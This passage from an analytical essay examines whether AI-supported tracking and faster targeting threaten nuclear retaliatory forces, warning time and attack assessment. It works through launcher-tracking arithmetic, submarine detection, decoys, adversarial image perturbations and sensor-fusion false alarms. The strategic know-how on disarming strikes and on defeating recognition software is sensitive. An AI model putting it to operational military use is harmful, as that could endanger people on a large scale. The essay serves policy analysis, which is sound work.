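Revived weapons can also make a government more willing to attack. Gupta and Reddie argue that a country can have destabilising effects without matching American technology, as long as it is good enough to exploit the weaknesses of a force built around a few very expensive weapons. A government that expects to exhaust its opponent's interceptors in a day may see the following days as a good time to strike. Azerbaijan's biplanes helped its 2020 offensive succeed. But Azerbaijan was the richer and better-armed side, so the case does not show that old weapons embolden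 weaker states.

Defenders are already buying more interceptors. The Pentagon's *FY2027 Weapons* lists a request of $14.0 billion for PAC-3 MSE missiles, up from $1.6 billion the year before. The main reasons are the war with Iran and depleted stocks, and old Chinese jets are at most a small part. But the request gives an idea of how expensive it is to counter cheap attackers with the best missiles. Ukraine's interceptor drones are a much cheaper way to stop Shaheds, but according to Layton they would not work against a converted fighter.

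## Whether AI-supported tracking threatens retaliatory forces

Networks like those used in Iran and Ukraine would threaten nuclear stability most directly if they could destroy an opponent's retaliatory forces. Russia and China protect some nuclear missiles by carrying them on trucks that can leave their bases in a crisis. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep nuclear missiles on submarines. Better tracking could make these weapons as exposed as missiles in fixed silos.

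In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Lieber and Press argued that technology was eroding states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals from counterforce, meaning attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces. Silos have become more exposed. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, calculates that two warheads from American Minuteman III missiles had a 79 per cent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and would have about a 96 per cent chance today. The increase comes from better guidance, not AI, but vulnerable silos leave a state more dependent on the forces it can hide.

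### The steps of a disarming attack

An attacker would have to find each mobile launcher, distinguish it from other vehicles, follow it, send its position to a weapon and hit it before it moved away. The attacker would have to do this to every launcher at nearly the same time, because the first explosions would reveal the attack and any surviving launchers could then fire. To escape retaliation altogether, it would also need to destroy the silos and submarines and intercept any missiles launched by the surviving forces.

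Mobile launchers are easiest to hit before they disperse. The AI policy researcher Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep theirs in garrisons in peacetime, so a surprise attack would need little tracking. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) warn in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that, in a crisis, satellites that spotted launchers preparing to leave could give an attacker a brief opportunity to strike first.

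Ordinary satellite cameras are not enough to track the launchers once they are on the road, because the cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that these conditions hold for about 30 per cent of all hours over land. Two American submarine bases and two bomber bases were all visible at once for less than 1 per cent of 2021. Radar works at night and through cloud. One radar mode produces detailed images of stationary objects, and another detects moving vehicles by a slight shift in the frequency of the reflected waves. The second mode cannot detect a launcher that has stopped.

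Continuous radar coverage by satellite used to be too expensive. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office examined a set of 21 large radar satellites. They would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and could have imaged a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. ICEYE, a Finnish company, now builds small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. Each covers about a hundredth as much ground per orbit as the large design, so persistent coverage would take hundreds or thousands of them. In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, MacDonald simulated the tracking of launchers and found that it would take 50 or more satellites and a few hundred billion dollars.

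A radar satellite also needs a clear line of sight. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, the Chinese arms control scholar Li (2007) considers a launcher 3.1 metres high on a street lined with three-storey buildings. The buildings hide it from any satellite behind them that is less than 51 degrees above the horizon. The radar also cannot detect the launcher from almost directly overhead. Given both limits, Li estimates that the satellite would have less than a one in four chance of detecting the launcher. Roadside trees could hide it almost completely.

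AI contributes most to the next step, recognising launchers in more images than people could examine. The main difficulty is that launchers are rare. Suppose that 50 of them share the roads with 200,000 heavy trucks, and that software recognises 99 per cent of the launchers but mistakes 1 per cent of the trucks for launchers. It will flag about 2,050 vehicles, about 2,000 of them trucks. If it mistook only one truck in 10,000, there would still be 20 false targets.

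Software's estimates of its own accuracy may also be wrong. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force program trained to recognise a single missile seen at an oblique angle. When testers in 2021 showed it several missiles from almost directly above, it was right 25 per cent of the time but estimated its success rate at 90 per cent. Newer software is surely better, but an opponent may keep its best hiding methods for wartime, which would leave developers with no examples of them to train on.

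### How far a launcher can drive

If a network loses track of a launcher ten minutes before a weapon arrives, the launcher can travel about 8.3 kilometres in that time at 50 kilometres an hour. It could then be anywhere in a circle of about 218 square kilometres. This area grows with the square of the delay, so tripling the delay makes it nine times as large.

Li's figures allow a rough estimate of how many nuclear warheads an attacker would need to cover such a circle. A 100-kiloton warhead destroys a typical launcher within about 2.9 kilometres. Allowing for the overlap needed to avoid gaps, each warhead covers about 16.5 square kilometres. If the launcher has to stay on the road, the attacker can aim at the roads alone, and Li put China's average road density at 0.17 kilometres per square kilometre.

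| Minutes since last sighting | Distance the launcher can cover | Area it may be in | Warheads to cover the whole area | Warheads to cover the roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 km | 9 sq km | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 8.3 km | 218 sq km | about 13 | about 6 |
| 24 | 20 km | 1,257 sq km | about 76 | about 37 |
| 30 | 25 km | 1,963 sq km | about 119 | about 58 |

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) reports that some analysts who think real-time tracking of mobile launchers is possible assume that satellites would pass over the roads every 24 minutes, with drones filling the gaps. Without the drones, a launcher could be 20 kilometres away by the next pass. The weapon's flight adds a further 20 to 40 minutes for long-range ballistic missiles and hours for cruise missiles, according to Fetter and Sankaran.

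Li assumed that a missile from an American submarine 4,000 kilometres away would arrive in 14 minutes, and that the launchers would drive at 20 to 40 kilometres an hour. Destroying each launcher would then take 2 to 16 warheads. Li expected China to have about 20 launchers, so the United States would have needed at most 320 of the 1,632 warheads of this type on its submarines. Li concluded that mobility alone could not protect such a small force, and that the launchers had to stay out of sight.

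Conventional missiles cannot cover an area like this. If each one destroyed any launcher within 50 metres, it would take about 370 of them to cover the 37 kilometres of road in the ten-minute circle. Each missile would instead have to receive new positions in flight or recognise the launcher by itself, which is another task for AI. The United States doesn't let its nuclear missiles receive updates after launch, because an enemy might interfere with them. One expert told Press that if enemy weapons accepted such updates, "we'd be in there in a minute".

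### The chance of destroying every launcher

Suppose the attacker overcomes these problems well enough to have a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers. On average, 2.5 launchers survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.9 per cent against each launcher.

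In practice the outcomes would be linked, because one network would track all the launchers. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance that the network fails and all 50 launchers survive, perhaps because the defender has jammed the satellites or found a disguise that fools the software. If the network works, the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher. The overall chance of destroying any one launcher is still about 95 per cent (0.96 × 0.99), but the other odds are very different.

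| | Independent outcomes | Shared network |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of destroying any one launcher | 95% | 95% |
| Average number of survivors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Chance of destroying all 50 | 8% | 58% |
| Chance that no more than two survive | 54% | 95% |
| Chance that all 50 survive | practically zero | 4% |

Shared tracking makes both a perfect strike and a total failure much more likely. Missile defence makes attempting such a strike look even more attractive. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of success. In theory, they could stop two or three simple missiles, but not 50. However, the attacker could not measure the risk of a shared failure beforehand, because only a war would reveal all of the opponent's countermeasures.

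Small arsenals are in more danger than large ones. If an attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, it has about a 60 per cent chance of destroying all of them when a state has ten, compared with about 8 per cent when it has 50.

### Submarines

Seawater blocks most of the signals that reveal a truck. Radar waves hardly penetrate it and light soon fades, so searchers rely mainly on sound to find submarines. Sound can travel very far through a layer of deep water centred roughly 600 to 1,200 metres down at middle latitudes. The US Navy's network of underwater microphones, SOSUS, uses this layer. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), SOSUS can detect a source of less than one watt several hundred kilometres away, but only if the sound enters the layer. Shipbuilders work hard to make submarines quiet, and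 a faint noise does not reveal what made it.

AI can help separate a submarine's sound from those of ships, waves and whales, and choose where to search. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz mentions Task Force Ocean, an American naval research programme that aimed to train software to track better than people do. Even very good software can only analyse sounds that reach a microphone.

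Following a submarine is harder than detecting it once. A submarine moving quietly at 5 knots could be anywhere within about 155,000 square kilometres a day after detection, an area slightly larger than England and Wales. An underwater drone could try to trail it, but a small drone has limited power and must also be quiet. It would also struggle to report what it found, because radio barely works under water and sound carries little data. Surfacing to transmit might mean losing the submarine, and a loud acoustic signal would reveal the drone.

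Narrow passages, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, are better places to wait for submarines, and British and Chinese submarines have to pass through known chokepoints. Horowitz thinks monitoring even these would take so many sensors that it would require advances in batteries and miniaturisation as well as in AI. But Britain may have only one missile submarine on patrol at a time, so an attacker would need to destroy only one submarine at sea.

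Satellites might also find submarines. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) proposes using radar satellites to detect submarines' wakes and laser satellites to find submarines as deep as 200 metres, though the lasers need clear weather. Fetter and Sankaran are far more doubtful about wakes. A shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which radar might detect if its operators already knew where to look. At 5 knots and a depth of 100 metres, a submarine raises no detectable waves, so captains who stay slow and deep can evidently avoid wake detection.

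*Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (2026) revisits the idea of detecting particles from a submarine's reactor. An earlier study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, judged the idea rather negatively. In the published exchange *New Era or New Error?*, Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for applying their claim to American missile submarines.

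A breakthrough in tracking would still be hard to counter quickly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first of a new class of American missile submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. If AI greatly accelerated research, a rival might find a weakness in existing submarines years before a navy could build one without it.

### The attack on Russian bomber bases

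On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones, the clearest recent case of a conventional attack on nuclear-capable forces. Its security service had smuggled the drones into Russia and hidden them in wooden cabins on trucks. Once the trucks were near the bases, operators opened the cabin roofs by remote control. The service said that 117 drones took part and that one of the bases was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, including Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and about ten of those destroyed.

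AI apparently had a supporting role. Pilots steered the drones by video over Russian mobile phone networks. The security service said that some drones that lost their signal continued along a planned route with the help of AI and detonated automatically when they reached the chosen target. Developers had reportedly trained the software on old Soviet bombers in a Ukrainian museum. It is unclear how many of the hits depended on AI.

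The attack showed that cheap drones can destroy nuclear-capable aircraft deep inside a nuclear power. It did not test the tracking of hidden forces, because the bombers stood in the open at well-known bases. It also did not come close to disarming Russia, which keeps most of its long-range nuclear warheads on land-based missiles and submarines. Even by Ukraine's count, about two-thirds of the bombers that carry cruise missiles escaped.

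Russia answered with conventional missiles and drones. Its 2024 nuclear doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks that would disrupt its ability to retaliate, so this restraint is somewhat reassuring. But the bombers had been firing conventional missiles at Ukraine, which gave Ukraine an obvious reason to attack them, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with. Russia might interpret an American attack on the same bases very differently.

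The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons using AI-made targeting plans could strike nuclear-related sites and provoke nuclear retaliation. It adds that India attacked such sites during its 2025 conflict with Pakistan, though India denied hitting a nuclear storage site. That conflict did not turn nuclear.

### Countermeasures

According to Ellison and colleagues, the main ways to protect retaliatory forces are larger numbers, concealment, mobility, hardening and looser control over launch orders. Many forms of concealment are cheap. MacDonald found that low-cost or existing countermeasures could defeat radar tracking, and therefore thought radar satellites were unlikely to upset stability by exposing mobile missiles. Because satellite orbits are predictable, crews can choose when to move and when to wait under cover.

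Disguising a launcher can work as well as hiding it. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile long-range missile in a vehicle that looked like an ordinary heavy truck. Decoys increase the number of warheads an attacker needs. If 50 launchers each have four decoys that the attacker can't tell from the real launcher, the attacker must hit 250 targets. At 13 warheads per target, that takes 3,250 warheads instead of 650. Fetter and Sankaran think that a state could also deploy hundreds of fake radio transmitters for every real one and use generative AI to make their signals convincing.

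Defenders can also try to fool the recognition software. Researchers have found that tiny changes to an image can make software misclassify it. They have also found that changes designed for one program often work on others, so a defender may not need to see the attacker's program. In 2020 researchers defeated 13 proposed methods of protecting software against such changes. This approach is less certain to work on a muddy truck that several kinds of sensor observe from different angles.

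A hidden launcher needs guards and often a separate warhead crew, whose vehicles and radio messages can reveal its location, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016). Li proposed that China move its missiles occasionally in peacetime, in cloudy weather, and send the warheads later in small vehicles. This would also avoid a sudden dispersal during a crisis, which an opponent might mistake for preparation to attack.

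A state can also build more launchers. At Li's upper figure of 16 warheads per launcher, an attacker would use 1,600 warheads against 100 launchers, nearly all of the 1,632 in Li's example. However, the rival may build more warheads in response.

### Would a large lead in AI make a disarming attack possible?

Pimpale thinks that cost, rather than physics, has prevented disarming attacks so far, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by 90%. The leading country could then afford vast numbers of satellites, underwater drones and interceptors. An opponent can overwhelm the defence by building more missiles if a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, but not if the interceptor costs $100,000.

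Pimpale's own evidence suggests a smaller saving. Research and administration make up roughly 50 to 70 per cent of spending at the two rocket companies Pimpale examines, so even if AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall only to roughly 30 to 50 per cent of their present level. A tenfold cut would also require savings of two-thirds or more on manufacturing, materials and parts. Pimpale expects some savings there because much of the price of specialised parts pays for engineering and testing. The lead would still have to last through years of construction, much of it visible to rivals.

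Press relies less on a future leap in AI than on trends already under way, such as the growing number and variety of sensors and faster processing of their data. Press accepts that opponents could fool early AI programs, but argues that hiding will get harder as the software learns from more data, because finding subtle patterns in noise is the essence of machine learning. This argument is plausible for signals that sensors pick up, but it does not address Li's point about trees and buildings or the problem of communicating under water.

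Horowitz doubts that tracking and striking launchers in real time will work. So many steps could go wrong, especially against an opponent trying to hide the launchers, that a leader would probably hesitate to try it. Horowitz accepts that the danger would be greater if technology advanced faster than most experts assume, and in mathematics it has. AI researchers in a 2017 survey that Horowitz cites expected, on average, that software would need about 45 years to do mathematical research, but Pimpale notes that OpenAI's systems have already made discoveries in mathematics. Those discoveries don't solve the physical problems of tracking submarines, but similar systems might speed up research on those problems.

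### When fear of vulnerability is enough

Horowitz also argues that a state unsure of its ability to retaliate may be tempted to accept unreliable software in its nuclear forces for the sake of speed, while a confident state has little reason to. Horowitz contrasts cautious American officials with Russia, which has worked on the nuclear-armed underwater drone Poseidon, and suggests that North Korea and Pakistan may find automation attractive. The pattern is plausible but rests on few cases. Horowitz also offers another possible explanation, that autocratic leaders may want automation because they distrust their own officers.

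If Horowitz is right, AI tracking could do harm even if it does not work, because a government that believes its launchers are exposed will lose confidence in them and may take more risks. Press writes that even sceptics about AI concede that the people who run nuclear forces will be less sure that those forces would survive an attack.

An attacker's false belief that AI tracking works is also dangerous. In the earlier example of secure missiles, a government expected to lose 95 if it struck first and 100 if its rival did. If it wrongly believes that AI tracking would cut the loss from striking first to 40, it will attack once it sees more than a 40 per cent chance of being attacked, and will then lose 95. Its rival cannot be sure what it believes, so the rival has more reason to fear an attack.

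Trinkunas and Lin describe a similar problem with conventional attacks on nuclear forces. An attacker may think such an attack is less risky than a nuclear strike because it expects the victim to hesitate before responding with nuclear weapons. States that fear these attacks may rely more on nuclear weapons or lower their threshold for using them. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued in a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that AI could encourage arms races and riskier postures even if it left deterrence intact.

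Fear of tracking may partly explain China's nuclear build-up. For years China accepted a vulnerable arsenal, but it has since begun to build a force that can be sure of retaliating. Li, a Chinese expert, took the threat seriously long before it was real, assuming in a 2007 study that the United States would deploy 21 radar satellites between 2015 and 2020, which it never did. But Press links the build-up to China's growing power and international activity, and fear of tracking may have been a minor motive.

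Fear of vulnerability can also lead governments to make their forces safer, as it did when the superpowers put missiles on submarines. But building a submarine takes much longer than adopting a policy of launching missiles on warning of an attack.

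## How much time remains for warning and attack assessment

A government that plans to launch its missiles on warning needs the warning to be early and accurate. Strategic warning consists of signs, days or weeks ahead, that an opponent is preparing to attack. Tactical warning is sensor evidence that an attack is already under way, which officers must check and interpret in an attack assessment.

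Official documents do not always distinguish warning that comes days before an attack from warning that comes minutes before it. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines a 2011 document from US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces. Under the document's definition, strategic warning may come minutes, hours, days or longer before hostilities, so the term covers both a spy's report and a satellite alarm. The distinction matters here because AI and networks affect the days before an attack differently from the last half hour.

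### Fewer signs before an attack

Large armies take a long time to prepare for war, and their preparations are hard to hide. In Lussier's Cold War estimates, the least prepared Soviet divisions needed between 25 and 90 days to get ready. Russian troops gathered around Ukraine for months before the invasion of February 2022, where commercial satellites could see them, and American officials warned publicly that an invasion was coming.

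Dispersed forces and uncrewed weapons give fewer signs of a coming attack. Russia evidently noticed nothing before Ukraine's hidden drones attacked its bomber bases in June 2025. China's converted J-6s are already at airfields near Taiwan, so their presence does not indicate when an attack would come. Software improvements are even harder to observe, because an army can improve its targeting without moving a vehicle. A targeting staff of 20 also gives fewer signs than a staff of 2,000, because there are fewer people to call in at night and fewer who might leak the plans.

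The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chapter 2 U.S. China Security and Foreign Affairs Year in Review* (2025) reports that China has improved its ability to attack Taiwan "with little advance warning". The commission, which advises Congress, mentions new amphibious ships, stealth fighters and drones in the same passage, but not AI. To occupy the island, China would still have to load troops, vehicles and fuel onto ships, which satellites can observe. Taiwan might therefore get days of warning of an invasion but almost no warning of the missile strikes that open it.

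AI can also improve strategic warning by searching satellite images for unusual activity. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study requested by Congress, found that American agencies had lost much of their Cold War habit of tracking the routine behaviour of an opponent's nuclear forces every day. Software is well suited to this work, but an opponent can still mislead it by holding exercises so often that preparations for war look normal.

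Even one extra day of strategic warning would probably help more than several extra minutes of tactical warning. Bombers could move to other airfields and more submarines could put to sea, so a surprise attack would destroy less. Officials could also prepare options before the first alarm, which is why Chambers and colleagues recommended better strategic warning.

### The time budget after a launch

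Once missiles are in the air, simple subtraction gives the time available to a leader:

decision time = flight time − detection − assessment − conferring − transmission of orders

Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, gives the clearest public figures in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), which describes what would happen if Russia fired intercontinental missiles at the United States. An infrared satellite detects the missiles' hot exhaust after about a minute. Warning teams must report by the fourth minute how confident they are that North America is under threat. Officials then contact the president and advisers, and by the tenth minute the head of Strategic Command has explained the options.

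Russian warheads start to land after 27 to 30 minutes. Sending the order and preparing the missiles takes about five minutes, and firing them all takes another five. The president therefore has to decide by about the seventeenth minute if the missiles in silos are to launch before they are hit.

| | Intercontinental missile | Submarine missile from 4,000 km away | Supersonic cruise missile from 300 km away |
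|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 27 min | 14 min | about 5 min |
| Detection | 1 min | 1 min | over 4 min if it flies low |
| First assessment | 3 min | 3 min | no public figure |
| Reaching and briefing the leader | 6 min | 6 min | no public figure |
| Sending the order and preparing missiles | 5 min | 5 min | no public figure |
| Firing the silo missiles | 5 min | 5 min | not applicable |
| Left for the decision | 7 min | none (6 min too few) | under 1 min for all remaining steps |

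For an intercontinental missile, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports that analysts estimate the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* allows two or three minutes at best.

Part of the difference may come from how much confirmation the president wants. In Blair's timeline, ground radars detect the missiles only between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, because the missiles must first rise into view. A president who waits until the fifteenth minute for radar confirmation has two minutes left, which is close to Lewis's figure.

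The submarine column applies Blair's steps to the 14-minute flight that Li assumed for a missile fired from 4,000 kilometres away. No time remains for a decision, and the silo missiles could escape only if officials shortened the earlier steps by more than six minutes. Submarine missiles could arrive even sooner on a low path. Gronlund and Wright (1992) calculated in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs* that existing American and formerly Soviet missiles could reach bomber bases this way from up to about 2,000 kilometres away, and perhaps 3,000. They would have needed a new manoeuvring warhead to hit hardened targets. The CIA (1982) had seen no sign that the Soviet Union was developing missiles for such flights.

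A quick attack from the sea threatens bombers and leaders more than silos. Chambers and colleagues consider an attack on the national leadership the most worrying case for decision time. Blair writes that stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines near the American coast would probably reach their targets undetected, leaving no tactical warning.

The figure for a conventional strike comes from the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Rana Sanaullah, an aide to Pakistan's prime minister, said the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an Indian BrahMos cruise missile heading for Nur Khan air base carried a nuclear warhead (The Week, *Did BrahMos attack on Nur Khan set off nuclear alarms in Pakistan*, 2025). This is one politician's claim, and *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia*, an essay on the crisis, calls it unverified.

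The missile's speed and the limited range at which ground radar can detect low-flying missiles make the claim plausible. A BrahMos covers almost a kilometre a second. Over level ground, a radar antenna 15 metres high can detect a missile flying at an altitude of 50 metres from about 45 kilometres away, roughly 45 seconds before it reaches the radar. If the missile came from 300 kilometres away, it would have been undetectable to that radar for more than four of its five minutes in the air. An airborne radar, or a missile that flew higher, would have given Pakistan more warning.

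### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before the enemy's warheads arrive. American officials usually call their version "launch under attack". The idea dates from the late 1950s. According to the National Security Archive, Jerome Wiesner, a White House science adviser, pointed out in 1959 that sensors able to detect a Soviet launch could give the United States time to fire its missiles before it lost them. The first radars built for this purpose gave fifteen minutes' warning.

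Satellites later almost doubled that warning time. The United States launched its first Defense Support Program warning satellite in 1970 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). A satellite that detects a launch after one minute gives 26 minutes' warning of a missile with a 27-minute flight. Better sensors have therefore lengthened tactical warning before, and the extra time helped make launch on warning practical. The Carter and Reagan administrations wrote the option into American war plans, according to documents collected by the National Security Archive (2019).

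Chambers and colleagues defend keeping the option to launch American missiles before an incoming attack arrives. They argue that a Russian planner who cannot count on destroying those missiles in their silos has less reason to attack. Critics reply that the option could turn a false warning into a nuclear war.

How much a president would lose by waiting to launch the silo missiles depends on the other nuclear forces. In Blair's timeline, American submarines begin firing after 35 to 40 minutes, when Russian warheads have already landed, and bombers attack hours later. A president who waits may lose the silo missiles but still has the submarines at sea. This is why successive administrations have kept the option of launching before warheads land but have not relied on it. Chambers and colleagues expect strong pressure to launch only during a massive attack that seems likely to succeed, and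 they consider such an attack extremely unlikely.

China appears to be moving towards launch on warning. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on China estimates that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds and that an alert can reach a command centre in three or four minutes, according to Erickson (2025). These times are close to Blair's for the United States. They do not include the time Chinese leaders would take to confer, and leaders who had never practised the steps after the alert could easily use up the time available.

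### Faster weapons, faster software

Most of the threat to tactical warning comes from weapons rather than AI. An intercontinental missile takes about as long to reach its target as it did in 1970. Submarines shorten warning by launching from close range, BrahMos missiles by flying fast, and stealthy cruise missiles by avoiding detection until late in their flight. Chambers and colleagues expected advanced cruise missiles and fast manoeuvring weapons to reduce decision time further. Manoeuvring weapons also make attack assessment harder, because observers cannot tell the target from the weapon's path until late in the flight.

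AI saves time mainly before the launch, when staff choose targets and write plans. An attacker that once needed a day to plan a strike may need less than an hour, which reduces strategic warning but does not change the 27 minutes in Blair's timeline.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes how AI in conventional war could indirectly affect nuclear launch policy. A government may fear that AI will make conventional war so fast that it could lose before it had time for a reasoned nuclear decision. It might then adopt launch on warning or give commanders advance authority to fire. But Horowitz notes that nuclear war plans already allow for sudden conventional defeat. This objection is convincing for a country with many secure submarines, but less so for one whose leaders and command links are at a few known sites.

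AI might also save time, mainly in the nine minutes that Blair allots to assessment and briefing. If software halved these, the president would have 11.5 minutes instead of seven. There is less to gain from faster detection, which already takes only about a minute, or from the final steps, which depend on crews and machinery.

But software cannot make a missile rise into a radar's view any sooner. A president who waits for the radars would still have only two minutes after the fifteenth minute. The 4.5 minutes that AI saves would be spent considering an alarm that only satellites had reported, unless the government took the tempting but risky step of letting software replace radar confirmation.

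### Who gets the saved minutes

In a nuclear attack, the missiles' flight time limits how long the president has to decide. If officials finish their briefing early, the president has more time to decide, unless someone adds steps or demands an earlier answer.

Conventional combat has no such deadline. Each side gains by acting before the other, so a commander who receives a target list ten minutes earlier will usually strike ten minutes earlier, whether a person or a program carries out the next step in the kill chain. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that AI could shorten decision time so much that people have to rely on AI to keep up. The procedure would then still require human approval, but people would have little time to disagree.

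Even without AI, military organisations were already giving up checks to act faster. The 2011 Strategic Command instruction requires an operator in peacetime to take two separate actions to send a report of a missile in a regional conflict, but the site commander may reduce this to one in a crisis or war. Richter and Tom (2026) report in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that the director of a missile force research office in China won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

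The Arms Control Association reports that General Anthony Cotton, then the head of U.S. Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping the technology under human authority. This would help a president if AI sped up preparation for a decision, but making the decision itself sooner would help only if the original deadline was too late.

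### How much an alarm proves

Most of the alarms from a very accurate sensor can still be false, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of an attack in a given period is 1 in 10,000. A satellite system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 periods without an attack.

In a million such periods there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 1,100 alarms would be real, so the chance that an alarm signals a real attack is about 9 per cent.

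Now add a radar that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently. It confirms 98 of the 99 real attacks, but only about one of the 1,000 false alarms. When both report an attack, the chance that it is real is about 99 per cent. In the usual notation, with *p* as the prior chance of attack, *d* as the detection rate and *f* as the false-alarm rate, the chance after two independent alarms is

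*pd*² / (*pd*² + (1 − *p*)*f*²)

The American warning system uses what specialists call dual phenomenology. Chambers and colleagues explain that two independent sources must confirm an attack using different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. An infrared satellite may register sunlight reflected from a cloud as a rocket plume, but radar will detect no missile there.

The prior chance of attack matters as much as the equipment. If officers estimate that chance at 1 in 100 during a severe crisis, a single alarm means a 91 per cent chance of attack instead of 9 per cent. Officers are right to take the political situation into account, and Chambers and colleagues list this among the safeguards against false alarms. But if fear leads officers to exaggerate the danger, they will also trust a faulty sensor too much.

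For shorter-range missiles, Hayes reports that American commanders in regional conflicts have chosen what they call "assured" warning, which puts fast reports ahead of unambiguous ones and accepts more false alarms. This makes sense for troops because they lose little by taking cover unnecessarily. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 100 but real missiles arrive in one period out of ten, an alarm is right about 92 per cent of the time. In peacetime, with the chance of real missiles back at 1 in 10,000, an alarm from the same sensor would be right about 1 per cent of the time, so software tuned to protect troops would be a very poor guide for a president.

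### When one model reads both sensors

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one picture. It can cancel out noise in one sensor, keep working when another fails, and find a weak target sooner. But a fused result is a single judgement, and it may be mistaken for confirmation by two sensors.

Suppose a single AI model interprets both the satellite and radar data. If it detects a false plume in the satellite data, it becomes more likely to classify an ambiguous radar track as a missile. The radar channel then repeats some of the satellite's false alarms. The table uses the earlier numbers and varies only how often the radar channel repeats a satellite false alarm.

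| Share of satellite false alarms that the radar channel repeats | Chance of a real attack when both report one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 99% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 100% | 9% |

If the radar channel repeats half of the first channel's false alarms, its report raises the chance of attack only from 9 to 16 per cent. An officer who believes the channels are independent will tell the president that the chance is 99 per cent. Even a weak link between the errors makes a large difference, since repeating one false alarm in ten lowers the chance from 99 to 50 per cent.

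These numbers are only an illustration, because no public data exist on how closely errors would be linked in a real warning system. But errors can be linked without any unusual fault. Two separate programs could also share errors if their developers trained them on the same simulations.

Richter and Tom see a risk of this in China. They describe Chinese military research that uses machine learning to combine missile data from many sensors into one assessment, which can make it hard to trace a detection back to a particular sensor. They also cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI. The main worry in those writings was missing a real attack, while American analysts worried more about false alarms. Asia Times describes a Chinese proposal to join satellites, aircraft, ships and ground radars in one "big-data platform".

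There is little evidence about actual Chinese procedure. Research papers show what engineers want to build, and Richter and Tom acknowledge that outsiders cannot judge with high confidence whether China requires two independent confirmations. Chinese officers might use a fused result as advice and check each sensor separately. Richter and Tom suggest looking for "dual algorithms", in which separate programs assess the data from each type of sensor. This would preserve some independence if the programs were also trained on different data.

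### Training without attacks

Horowitz points out that developers would have to train nuclear warning software on simulated data, because no large dataset of real nuclear attacks exists. This limits launch detection less than some other tasks, since software can learn what a launch looks like from satellite records. Warning satellites have observed decades of missile tests and space launches, and they detected Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

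Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that deciding whether a launch is a threat requires political and military context that an AI system may lack. A test, a satellite launch and the first missile of a nuclear war may have similar plumes. There are no recordings of hundreds of missiles launching at once while an enemy jams radars and attacks satellites.

The shortage also makes it hard to test how well the software works. To be 95 per cent confident that a system detects at least 99 per cent of attacks, testers would need it to detect about 300 realistic attacks without a miss. Simulations can supply that many, but they test the software only against what their designers imagined. False-alarm rates are easier to measure because there are plenty of days without an attack, but a rate measured in peacetime may not hold in a war with decoys, damaged sensors and unfamiliar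 weapons.

### Entanglement

Conventional war can also destroy the sensors a country needs for nuclear warning. This is one form of entanglement, in which conventional and nuclear forces share sensors, bases, missiles or command links.

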